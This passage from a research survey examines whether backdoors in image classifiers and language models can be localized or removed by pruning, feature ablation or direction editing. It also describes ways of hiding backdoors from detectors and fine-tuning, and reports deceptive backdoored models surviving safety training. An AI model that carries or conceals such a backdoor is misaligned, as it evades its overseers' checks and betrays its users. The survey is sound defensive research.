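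More generally, no efficient scoring rule can make certain neurons stand out in networks with an undetectable backdoor but not in honest ones, even if the backdoor runs through only a few neurons. Otherwise, running the rule and checking for outliers would detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. ANP, CLP and fine-pruning use only the weights and clean data, which the tester also has, so their scores must look practically the same with and without the backdoor.

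Even if a backdoor is undetectable, a pruning rule could by luck remove the neurons that carry it. Some versions of fine-pruning cut the least active 20% of neurons in every network, backdoored or not, and these could include the backdoor neurons. But the defender would have no efficient way to confirm this, because an efficient check that succeeded only in backdoored networks would itself detect the backdoor.

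The argument also doesn't apply to anyone who has the trigger. The cosine backdoor's trigger adds the same key to every input, so subtracting a clean input from its triggered version reveals the key. Researchers who plant such a backdoor can therefore measure each neuron's response to the trigger and test that neuron's effect.

### Which attackers can do this

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a construction that works for any classifier. It adds a small circuit that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. However, the circuit may be visible in the weights, so this backdoor could be easy to localize.

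They also prove that anyone can rewrite a network, by adding one layer, so that it computes the same function but all its gradients are zero for any loss. Fine-tuning by gradient descent then changes nothing. Dormant neurons have a weaker form of this protection. But a defender who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that the weights had not changed, and would have good reason to be suspicious.

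Most attacks in the pruning literature poison the training data, and the theory for these attacks is more favorable to the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter the network only through the labels of the training examples. If training on those labels teaches the network which inputs are triggered, a defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule.

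Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the list, the attacker's models learned it with 86 to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85 to 93%. When it depended on a random combination of all 16, both stayed at about 50%, or chance. The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which defenders who prune do not have. The result also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule rather than detecting or removing the backdoor.

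### Towards modern networks

Two papers from May 2026 try to extend undetectability to the networks people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start from a trained image classifier and alter only its final fully connected layers. Under a hardness assumption that again derives from planted cliques, they prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from the original with random noise added to the same weights.

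Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object to this choice of reference because networks with this noise do not occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the reference gives essentially the same answers as the original, so any sound detector has to pass it as clean. That is a fair reply about detectors in principle. But a model repository might still be willing to reject every classifier with unexplained noise in its last layers, if it could detect the noise, since few honest developers would add any.

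The guarantee is also about what happens as networks grow, and the tested networks may be too small for it to apply. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 reference models had an average clean accuracy of 86.8%, and the backdoored ones 78.3%. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and it would often tell the two apart at this network size. The gap was only 0.2 points for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Choudhary and colleagues also ran three published detectors, whose average advantage was 0.12, although one reached 0.50 in two of the nine settings.

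Eggen and colleagues prove less but run more experiments. They strengthen a direction the trained network already uses to separate two classes, then optimise a faint trigger that pushes images of one class along it. They conjecture that detection is intractable, but the 2022 proof does not apply because it needs a random secret direction, and this direction can be estimated from the network.

They planted the backdoor in ResNet-18 and vision transformer models on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, 16 combinations in all. They then pruned each model until clean accuracy had fallen by about five points. For six of these combinations, the table shows the percentage of triggered images that received the attacker's label.

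| Network and classes | Clean network | Backdoored | Backdoored, then pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, basophil → eosinophil | 19 | 96 | 100 |
| ResNet-18, erythroblast → basophil | 49 | 90 | 66 |
| ResNet-18, deer → horse | 64 | 90 | 90 |
| Transformer, lymphocyte → monocyte | 25 | 98 | 44 |
| Transformer, car → truck | 91 | 95 | 95 |
| Transformer, fat tissue → background | 96 | 100 | 100 |

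Across all 16, the ASR after pruning was between 44% and 100%, and in 12 of them it was at least 89%. The first column makes some of these rates less impressive. The trigger for turning cars into trucks already fools a clean network 91% of the time, so the planted backdoor adds only four points, and no pruning method would be expected to bring the rate near zero. The blood-cell results are better evidence. Pruning removed most of the lymphocyte backdoor's effect in the transformer but had no effect on the basophil backdoor in the ResNet-18.

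Eggen and colleagues also ran fine-tuning and fine-pruning for five epochs, and report that neither neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. They stopped at five epochs because, they concede, fine-tuning for long enough always works, since it amounts to retraining. They attribute the backdoor's survival to its running along a direction the classifier needs. In the small networks, version B resists pruning for the same reason.

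### Removal without detection

An undetectable backdoor can still be removed. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the altered layers of their models for 20 epochs on 390 to 730 clean images. The proof of undetectability covers all of these models. On CIFAR-10, the backdoors in two of the three architectures kept an ASR above 99%. But the ASR fell from 80.4% to 3.1% in a ResNet-18 trained on house numbers, and from 75.0% to 4.9% in a small convolutional network trained on German traffic signs.

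Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for certain problems, a backdoor can be removed without first detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer is a linear function of the input, such as $f(x)=2x$. Suppose an attacker has rigged the model to output 99 at $x=10$, but its outputs elsewhere are almost always correct. To find $f(10)$ without querying the model at 10, the defender draws a random number, say 3, queries the model at 3 and 7, and adds the outputs to get $6+14=20$. Each query looks like an ordinary random input, so it is unlikely to hit a rigged one, and repeating the procedure with other random numbers makes an error even less likely. The full method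 has to choose queries that each resemble typical data, which takes considerably more care.

The guarantees cover these cases:

- If the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, the defender can correct the model's answer to any one input.
- If they are close to what the paper calls a Fourier-heavy function, the defender can produce an entire clean model. Such functions include yes-or-no rules that depend on only a few of the inputs, and shallow decision trees.

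All the assumptions are about the true labels, and the attacker may tamper with the model in any way. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no method can give this kind of security for every data distribution. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs are close to any of these functions, so the guarantees do not cover the image classifiers in the pruning experiments.

The defence treats the model as a black box and never reads its weights. It can remove every backdoor with certifiably high probability, but it doesn't show which neurons were responsible. Fine-tuning had already shown in practice that backdoors can be removed without locating those neurons, and the guarantee for this defence proves it.

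The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues offers a simpler defence, which averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. This makes small changes to an input harmless if the noise is larger than the trigger. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues point out in 2024 that the attacker can also rig the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one, for instance to have a particular person's tax return flagged, and then averaging over those inputs doesn't help.

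### Whether training concentrates a backdoor

The undetectable backdoors are the work of someone who tampers with random numbers or weights. For ordinary poisoning, the question is what training does with the trigger when left to itself. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, solve a case small enough for exact formulas, a single neuron with a linear and a quadratic part:

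$$f(x)=w^{\top}x+\tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^{\top}x)^2+c .$$

The data come from two bell-shaped clusters, one for each class. The attacker shifts a fraction $\pi$ of one class by a trigger of strength $\alpha$ and flips their labels. Without poisoned data, training sets $\beta$ to exactly zero, and the neuron is an ordinary linear classifier. With poisoned data, $\beta$ becomes negative in proportion to $\pi$ and to how well the direction $u$ lines up with the trigger. This makes the neuron detect the trigger, which the clean task does not require.

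With the detector, an attacker who poisons fewer examples doesn't have to strengthen the trigger as much. The trigger strength needed for a given ASR grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ if the network can only adjust its linear part, and as $\pi^{-1/4}$ with the detector. An attacker who poisons 100 times fewer examples needs a trigger 10 times as strong in the first case and about 3.2 times as strong in the second.

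Both ways of storing a backdoor from the small networks appear in this one neuron. The detector resembles version A's trigger neuron, which a defender could cut without harming the clean task. The linear part resembles version B, because the trigger's effect there is a slight tilt of the same weights that separate the classes. The formulas also give the balance between the two. Let $A$ be the trigger's size in units of the noise in the data. For small $\pi$, the detector accounts for a share

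$$\frac{A^2}{A^2+2}$$

of the rise in ASR that depends on the trigger's strength, compared with what a purely linear model would achieve. The share is a third at $A=1$ and 93% at $A=5$. If real networks behaved like this, strong triggers would produce backdoors that pruning can remove, while faint ones would mostly end up in shared weights. Researchers could test this by varying the strength of a single trigger and counting how many neurons a defence has to cut.

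The model is much simpler than a real network. Seddik and Seddik fix $u$ in the direction that best detects the trigger, although they find that gradient descent reaches 60 to 95% of the best possible alignment when $u$ is learned instead. The trigger is the same shift for every input, which excludes warped images and triggers that vary by input. Seddik and Seddik leave hidden layers and finite training sets to future work.

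Because the model has only one neuron, it also cannot show how a backdoor would be divided among the neurons in a layer. Suppose 512 neurons all had the same direction $u$. One of them could carry the whole of $\beta$, or each could carry a 512th of it, and the network would compute the same function with the same training error. A defender would find the backdoor in the first case by cutting one neuron, but in the second case cutting any one neuron would make almost no difference. The division in a real network must depend on things the formula leaves out, such as the starting weights, the penalties on large weights, or an attacker who spreads the backdoor out, as Grond's designers did.

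## Language models: neurons, attention heads and feature directions

In a language model it is harder still to say how a backdoor divides among neurons, because most of the information that passes between layers does not sit in neurons at all. The model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds to it twice:

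$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + A_\ell + M_\ell .$$

The attention heads produce $A_\ell$, which brings in information from earlier tokens. $M_\ell$ is the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, an ordinary layer of neurons that works on each token separately.

Every component reads the stream through its own weights, so a piece of information can lie along any direction in it. Zeroing single numbers in the stream can therefore fail where removing a direction works, as in version A's twin. MLP neurons pose a related problem because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Attention heads may also be involved in a backdoor, because many triggers are phrases and the model has to combine a phrase's tokens before any component can recognise it.

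To find useful directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_j h_j d_j .$$

Each $d_j$ is a feature direction, $h_j\ge 0$ is how strongly that feature fires, and $b$ is a constant. For any one token, nearly all the $h_j$ are zero.

### A Latin phrase that changes the language

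Antoun and colleagues used SAEs on Gaperon, the family of English-French models with the harmless Latin-phrase backdoor. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches English text to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" switches it to German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time. Antoun and colleagues build on an earlier study of the same family by Lasnier and others, which found that the triggers work through components the models already use for ordinary language, at 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Such components are poor candidates for pruning, since the model also relies on them when a user asks for French. Similarly, in *ToxScreen*, a backdoor trained into Llama-3.1-8B on phrases for Joe Biden also fired on the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with an ASR of up to 97%, so the model had evidently attached the behaviour to a concept it already had.

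Antoun and colleagues looked for trigger features by comparing three kinds of text:

- 5,000 English prompts with the trigger at the end
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate into the target language
- 100,000 samples of the text the models had been trained on, without the triggers

The translation requests are there because a feature that fires on them too may just stand for "French". Each feature gets a score, F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of its firings that fall on the trigger) and recall $R$ (the share of triggers on which it fires):

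$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

They then intervened on the ten best-scoring features, while the model continued 100 held-out prompts and a language-identification program labelled the output. To test necessity, they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, minus the set $S$ of suspected features:

$$\hat x_{\setminus S}=b+\sum_{j\notin S}h_j d_j .$$

The reconstruction is imperfect and can break the backdoor by itself, so they counted a result only if at least half of the triggered prompts still switched language with nothing cut. This rule was needed. Two residual-stream SAEs had a perfect French detector, but inserting either one took the French rate to zero before anyone had removed a feature. To test sufficiency, they added a feature's direction to clean prompts,

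$$x'=x+\alpha\,m_j d_j ,$$

where $m_j$ is an estimate of the feature's largest activation on clean text and $\alpha$ runs from 0.5 to 4.

A feature with a high F1 is a good detector, but it plays a causal role only if removing it stops the switch or adding it produces one. The table shows individual runs at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, with rates in percent. About 1% of the SAEs' training data contained the triggers.

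| Trigger and place | F1 of best feature | Clean prompts switching, feature added | Triggered prompts switching, nothing cut | Triggered prompts switching, features cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 1.000 | 1 | 97 | 100 |
| French, MLP | 1.000 | 1 | 99 | 98 |
| French, residual stream | 0.999 | 89 | 82 | 3 |
| German, attention | 1.000 | 0 | 93 | 96 |
| German, MLP | 1.000 | 0 | 94 | 90 |
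| German, residual stream | 0.999 | 0 | 92 | 0 |

The attention and MLP features detect the trigger perfectly, but removing them has almost no effect. Pruning by response to the trigger would have selected six candidates here, including these four ineffective ones. The failures do not quite prove that the four play no part. By layer 15 the trigger's signal is already in the residual stream, and attention there adds one contribution among many, so removing it may fail for the same reason that removing one of version C's two trigger neurons fails. Removing the detectors from several layers at once would settle whether they contribute.

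I would also be careful with the two successes, because those SAEs were trained towards an average of one active feature per token. Zeroing ten candidates may therefore leave almost nothing at the trigger's last token except the constant $b$, which would be closer to wiping the whole position than to removing a small part of it. However, the model still wrote English afterwards (in 89% of continuations in the French run and 97% in the German run), and the best single feature accounted for most of the effect (67 of 79 points for French and 90 of 92 for German).

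In the German row, one test finds a single direction that controls the behavior and the other does not. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which was less than 1% German, so one direction may not be enough to make the model start writing it. Another of their experiments counts against that explanation, because a single direction did make the model write German. They trained SAEs on text without any triggers, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger phrase, and a residual-stream feature from one of these SAEs made 93% of clean prompts continue in German.

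The steering formula may explain the discrepancy better. A perfect trigger detector never fires on clean text, so its $m_j$ should be close to zero, and steering it at four times $m_j$ would have almost no effect. Features from the trigger-free SAEs fire on ordinary text by construction, so they are steered more strongly. If this is right, the failed sufficiency tests are only weak evidence against the best detectors, but the evidence from the failed cuts is unaffected. The 93% result is also limited, because a general "write German" feature would pass the test even if it were unrelated to the backdoor. With the trigger-free SAEs inserted, the triggers rarely or never worked even before any feature was cut (16% for French, 0% for German), so cutting could not show whether the features were necessary.

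Features near the output play a third role, reflecting an output language that has already been determined. At layer 31, the best French feature had a recall of 95% but a precision of 19%, because it fired on French in general. A gradient-based estimate of importance identified such features as causes of the French output. But adding any of the candidates produced French in at most 3% of clean prompts, and removing them all raised the rate of French on triggered prompts from 71% to 77%.

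Cutting a feature can greatly change a model's behavior even when the feature detects the trigger poorly. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the best German feature in one group of layer-12 SAEs had an F1 score of only 0.246, yet the cut lowered the German rate by 86 points in one SAE from that group. Keeping only the features with the highest F1 scores would have missed it. The two models also differed in how often the French and German triggers shared strong detectors. In the larger model, they shared at least one in 13 of the 27 layers that had any to compare, whereas in the smaller model they shared none in 10 layers.

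### Removing half the heads

Antoun and colleagues knew what to look for and where. ToxScreen's pruning experiment tests a more basic question, whether backdoors are any more localized than the model's general abilities. The benchmark has about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The experiment pruned 10, 50 or 90% of the attention heads, whole MLP layers or single weights, and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives about 25%.

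Some of the backdoors make a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Removing half the heads lowered the average ASR of these backdoors from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the MLP layers lowered it to 7%. MMLU accuracy fell to between 43 and 45%, about three quarters of its former value. For backdoors that make the model hostile in tone, the same cuts lowered the ASR from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU fell from 58% to 44%. ToxScreen concludes that the backdoors for harmful requests are sparser than general ability, but the backdoors for hostile tone are not.

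The first conclusion is weaker than it looks, because guessing alone scores 25% on MMLU. Measured above that baseline, general ability fell from 33 points to about 19, a loss of roughly 42%. The harmful-answer backdoors lost 52 to 67%, which is modestly more, and the hostile-tone backdoors lost 43%, which is about the same. The starting ASR of 21% also means that many of the models barely had the backdoor to begin with.

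These cuts were not aimed at suspected neurons, so they test the relative fragility of two abilities more than the causal role of any part. Random pruning of single weights is one of the five strategies and would be the natural control, but ToxScreen's discussion does not compare it with the others. With 90% pruned, MMLU was at chance while the ASR of the hostile-tone backdoors rose to between 61 and 81%. A model that has lost its knowledge is very unlikely to be running a precise trigger mechanism, so the scoring may be counting broken output as hostile.

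### Removing one neuron in a thousand

DeCNIP, the method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, goes to the other extreme. It first searches for strings that make the model answer harmful requests, and uses them in place of the unknown trigger. It then compares each MLP neuron's mean activation on triggered harmful requests, $a_{\text{trig}}$, with a "normal" value that averages benign requests and harmful ones without the trigger. The main rule picks out neurons with both values positive and

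$$a_{\text{trig}}-a_{\text{normal}}>\eta,\qquad \frac{a_{\text{trig}}-a_{\text{normal}}}{a_{\text{normal}}}>\lambda,\qquad a_{\text{normal}}=\tfrac12(a_{\text{benign}}+a_{\text{harmful}}).$$

A second rule also selects neurons whose activation changes sign. DeCNIP multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a small factor (0.01 in the paper's settings and 0.1 in its ablation study) instead of removing the neurons.

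Changing about 0.1% of the neurons lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) over five models and four attacks from 65.2% to 2.9% with the strings the search had found, and to 2.5% with the real triggers. The next best defence, safety fine-tuning, lowered it to 22.6%. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the ASR fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. Scores on conversation, coding and instruction-following tests stayed at about 97% of their former level. So the behaviour depends on something in the suspected neurons.

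It is less clear that the neurons DeCNIP damps are specific to the backdoor. A neuron could ignore the trigger and respond only to harmful content, with a mean activation of 0 on benign requests and 4 on harmful ones, triggered or not. Its normal value would be 2, the difference 2 and the ratio 1, so the rule would select it with $\eta=1$ and $\lambda=0.25$, the settings for Llama-2-7B. The search for strings adds to the doubt, because the strings it found were mostly gibberish and bore little relation to the planted triggers. ToxScreen reports that gradient-guided searches of this type never recovered a planted trigger in its models, and instead converged on generic strings that get harmful answers out of a model whether or not it has a backdoor. DeCNIP may well be damping neurons that any successful jailbreak relies on, including the planted trigger, in which case it would be a good defence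 but a poor way to locate the neurons that cause the backdoor.

The ablation study is also evidence against a set of neurons used only by the backdoor. As the damping factor approached zero, where damping becomes pruning, the ASR stayed low but the scores for coding, conversation and instruction-following collapsed. Like the shared neuron in version B, the suspected neurons also contributed to the model's ordinary abilities.

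Removing only a small number of neurons isn't much evidence by itself that a method is precise, though it is often offered as such. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) unintentionally provides an example. Its method uses gradient descent to learn an on-off mask over all of a model's neurons, including those in its attention layers. Without a technical step that keeps the masks strictly on or off during training, the method removed only 0.10% of the neurons and the ASR was zero, but the score on a school mathematics test also fell from 72.5% to zero, and MMLU was at chance.

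With the step included, the method worked much better. Yu and colleagues planted three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B: a phrase that makes the model refuse, the letters "cf" that make it answer harmful requests, and a poetic style that makes it mislabel news articles. The search uses triggered examples, so it requires knowing the trigger. In Llama, removing 0.42% of the neurons cut the refusal backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0% on familiar prompts and 0.4% on a new dataset. The pruned model scored 72.0% on mathematics, and its MMLU score fell from 68.8% to 67.2%. The poetic backdoor was harder to remove. In Llama it still worked on 15% of familiar articles and 30% of new ones.

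They also tested sufficiency, which is rare in this literature. They trained a second mask alongside the first to find a small circuit that produces the backdoor with the rest of the network switched off. For the refusal backdoor, this circuit had an ASR of 100% in both models and did not produce the backdoor behavior on clean prompts.

Yu and colleagues interpret the two masks as two views of one backdoor circuit, separate from the model's ordinary abilities, but their results suggest that the masks differ and that the circuit overlaps heavily with the cleaned model. The circuit that can run the backdoor alone contains about 1.7% of the neurons in Llama, four times as many as the set whose removal stops the backdoor. In Qwen, the two sets contain 6.8% and 0.18%. The paper reports that the part of the larger circuit also present in the cleaned model contains 1.70% of the neurons in Llama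 and 6.75% in Qwen. If all these figures are shares of the same total, at least 97% of the neurons that can run the backdoor alone remain in the cleaned model.

Both tests may have succeeded with nearly disjoint sets because the learned circuit never ran the backdoor in the intact model. A search over on-off masks can assemble a working subnetwork from parts that do something else in the full network, and the training here rewarded exactly that. Or the circuit may be a real alternative path that the remaining neurons suppress, which would be more worrying for a defender. Injecting the circuit's activations on triggered inputs into the cleaned model would help distinguish these explanations.

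Which kind of component causes a backdoor is also less settled than a figure like 0.42% implies. In 2025, before *SafeSeek*, its first author Miao Yu and others used causal attribution to trace backdoors to a small number of attention heads. *SafeSeek* criticises such methods as slow, unstable and prone to finding isolated parts instead of whole circuits, but it reproduces the basic finding. Removing 3.6% of Llama's heads and no separate neurons lowered the refusal backdoor's ASR to 6.6% on familiar prompts and 14.4% on new ones, and barely changed performance on mathematics and MMLU. The same backdoor can be described as a set of neurons or a set of heads, and removal experiments alone are not enough to decide between the two descriptions.

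### A backdoor direction that overlaps with refusal

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, argue that a single direction in the residual stream, rather than particular neurons or heads, captures most of a backdoor. Their test models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, had three planted behaviours: insulting the user, refusing harmless requests, and inserting a secret key into program code. Each had one of two triggers, the word "BadMagic" or a line giving the current year. The method makes the generous assumption that the defender knows the trigger. The defender feeds the model 100 prompts with and without it, and the difference between the mean activations, after some cleaning up, gives the backdoor direction $b$, a vector of length 1.

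The obvious edit is to stop every layer from writing along $b$ by replacing each matrix $W$ through which a component writes to the stream with $W-b\,b^{\top}W$. In Gemma with the insult backdoor, this reduced the ASR from 100% to 5.5% but raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by 14 points. The direction $b$ overlaps with those the model uses to refuse.

Earlier work had found one direction behind refusal, but most of the backdoor direction's overlap with refusal lies outside that direction. Kim and colleagues therefore took four directions that separate refusals from compliant answers, and measured how closely the backdoor direction lines up with the space they span, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

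| Backdoor behaviour | Gemma, one refusal direction | Gemma, four | Qwen, one | Qwen, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Secret key in code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

A random direction in a space of 2,500 dimensions would score about 0.04 against four directions, so even the code backdoor overlaps more than expected by chance. The high values in the last row are expected, because the planted behaviour there is itself a refusal.

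Their method, NEEDLE, removes the backdoor direction without touching refusal. Let the columns of $R$ be the four refusal directions, and let $u=(I-RR^{\top})b$ be what remains of $b$ once its overlap with them is gone. The edit is

$$W' = W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2}.$$

Since $b^{\top}u=\|u\|^2$, $b^{\top}W'=0$, and the component can no longer write along $b$. Since $R^{\top}u=0$, $R^{\top}W'=R^{\top}W$, and the component's output along the refusal directions is unchanged. Removing $b$ and preserving refusal conflict when $b$ lies almost entirely inside the refusal space, because $u$ is then tiny and the division makes the edit large. Edits in early layers also change the input to later layers, so NEEDLE works upwards from layer 12 to 34 and adds a small correction at each one.

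With the full method, harmful answers in the Gemma example rose by 5.8 points instead of 14, and the ASR was 3%. When only the main refusal direction was protected, they rose by 11.6 points. Across all six backdoors, the average ASR was 1.7% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen, and general ability fell by less than 1%. The refusal backdoor in Qwen was the hardest to remove, with an ASR of 11.5% and 15.5% for its two triggers, as expected from the overlap. The method also worked on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, where the ASR was 0.5%, and on models that had been backdoored by retraining all their weights.

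To find the direction they remove, Kim and colleagues average over the tokens of the model's response, so for the insult backdoor they are comparing insults with ordinary answers. Decoding that direction into words gave "stupid" and "idiot". When they instead estimated the direction from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, removing it left Gemma's ASR at 100%, though Qwen's fell to 9%. In Gemma, then, the edit seems to remove the insult more than the link between trigger and insult. One could check by asking the edited model to write an insult without any trigger. The refusal backdoor is better evidence, because there they compared the same response text after prompts with and without the trigger, so the direction cannot simply reflect what the model wrote.

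The study used random directions as controls for the refusal directions, but not for the backdoor direction. Adding the main refusal direction to Gemma's activations raised its refusals of harmful requests from 1.6% to 34.4%, while random directions of equal size raised them to 9.4% at most. Removing all four refusal directions cut refusals from 95% to 18%, while removing random directions cut them to between 56% and 81%. Because random removals also reduced refusals, comparing only with the unmodified model would have overstated the effect of the refusal directions. The study also did not add the backdoor direction to clean prompts.

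### Features shared between backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues ran both tests on backdoor features, and the full results are messier than their abstract suggests. They fed triggered prompts to a backdoored Qwen3-8B and to its clean original, and kept the SAE features whose activation differed most between the two. Five features were selected for at least two of the three source backdoors (harmful answers, a threatening message, and a password lock). The researchers then suppressed and amplified each of the five in these three backdoors and in four others they had not used to select features.

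Excluding the password lock, where the trigger restores normal behaviour and the tests are reversed, there are 30 combinations of feature and backdoor. By my count, only 4 passed both tests, meaning that suppression lowered the ASR by at least 50% and amplification produced the behaviour on at least half of clean prompts. Another 9 passed only the suppression test, 6 passed only the amplification test, and 11 passed neither. In the clearest case, suppressing the feature removed 97% of the threatening-message backdoor, and amplifying it produced the message on 98% of clean prompts.

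None of the five did much for a backdoor that the researchers had written into the weights with an editing tool instead of training, where the best reduction was 42%. Trained backdoors do seem to share features, and a classifier built on features from one backdoor recognised triggered prompts for others better than chance. But a feature that affects insults, harmful advice and wrong labels alike is probably not specific to one backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that such features switch the model between modes of behaviour, but concede that their exact role is unclear. They compared the features with two broader directions in the stream, which transferred less reliably. They did not compare them with random features pushed equally hard, which matters because a large enough push along any of many directions might take a model out of its usual behaviour.

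### Retraining and adversaries

The next table sets out which of the four causal tests each study ran on the backdoor itself.

| Study | Necessity | Sufficiency | Specificity | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antoun and colleagues | yes | yes | partly: equally good detectors elsewhere had no effect | no |
| *ToxScreen* | yes, for large cuts | no | random weight pruning included, not singled out | no |
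| *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* | yes | no | no | no |
| Yu and colleagues | yes | yes, with the rest switched off | no | no |
| Kim and colleagues | yes | no | no | no |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |

The last column matters most to anyone deploying a cleaned model. Kim and colleagues leave relearning to future work, but there are reasons to expect backdoors to return. DeCNIP's damped neurons keep between 1% and 10% of their weight, so the pathway is weakened but still present, as in version D. NEEDLE edits nothing below layer 12, so any earlier components that recognise the trigger remain intact, and retuning would only have to reconnect them to the output. Fu and Gao's pruned adapter, the closest thing to a retuning test on a pruned language model, relearned its backdoor almost at once.

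None of these studies has attacked its own method. The closest test is ToxScreen's "ghost" training, in which the attacker penalises any change in the model's activations and outputs on clean text, to leave nothing for a detector to find. Backdoors that trigger a hostile tone survived this, with an average attack success rate of about 68% in models up to 7 billion parameters. Backdoors that switch off refusal mostly failed to form, with a rate of about 9% compared with 39% for ordinary training. This fits the overlap Kim and colleagues reported, since an attacker can hardly switch off refusal without disturbing parts of the model that clean prompts also use. But ToxScreen did not prune the ghost models. Mahmoud and colleagues say that an attacker who knows the shared features could design a backdoor that avoids them.

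Researchers are trying these methods because ordinary safety training can fail to remove backdoors, and there is more evidence about that training. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* summarises work by Hubinger and others (2024), who trained models with deliberately deceptive backdoors that survived standard safety training. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process, even after that reasoning had been distilled away.

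Smaller tests since then have had mixed results. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 100 clean examples, the average ASR was 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. The standard deviation was above 40 points in both, because some backdoors vanished while others barely changed. In DeCNIP's comparison, safety fine-tuning left the ASR at 54% in Llama-2-7B and 53% in Llama-3.1-8B, but at 3% or less in Gemma-2-9B and two Qwen models. All five models faced the same attacks, so the difference must come from the models themselves or from how strongly each one learned the backdoor.
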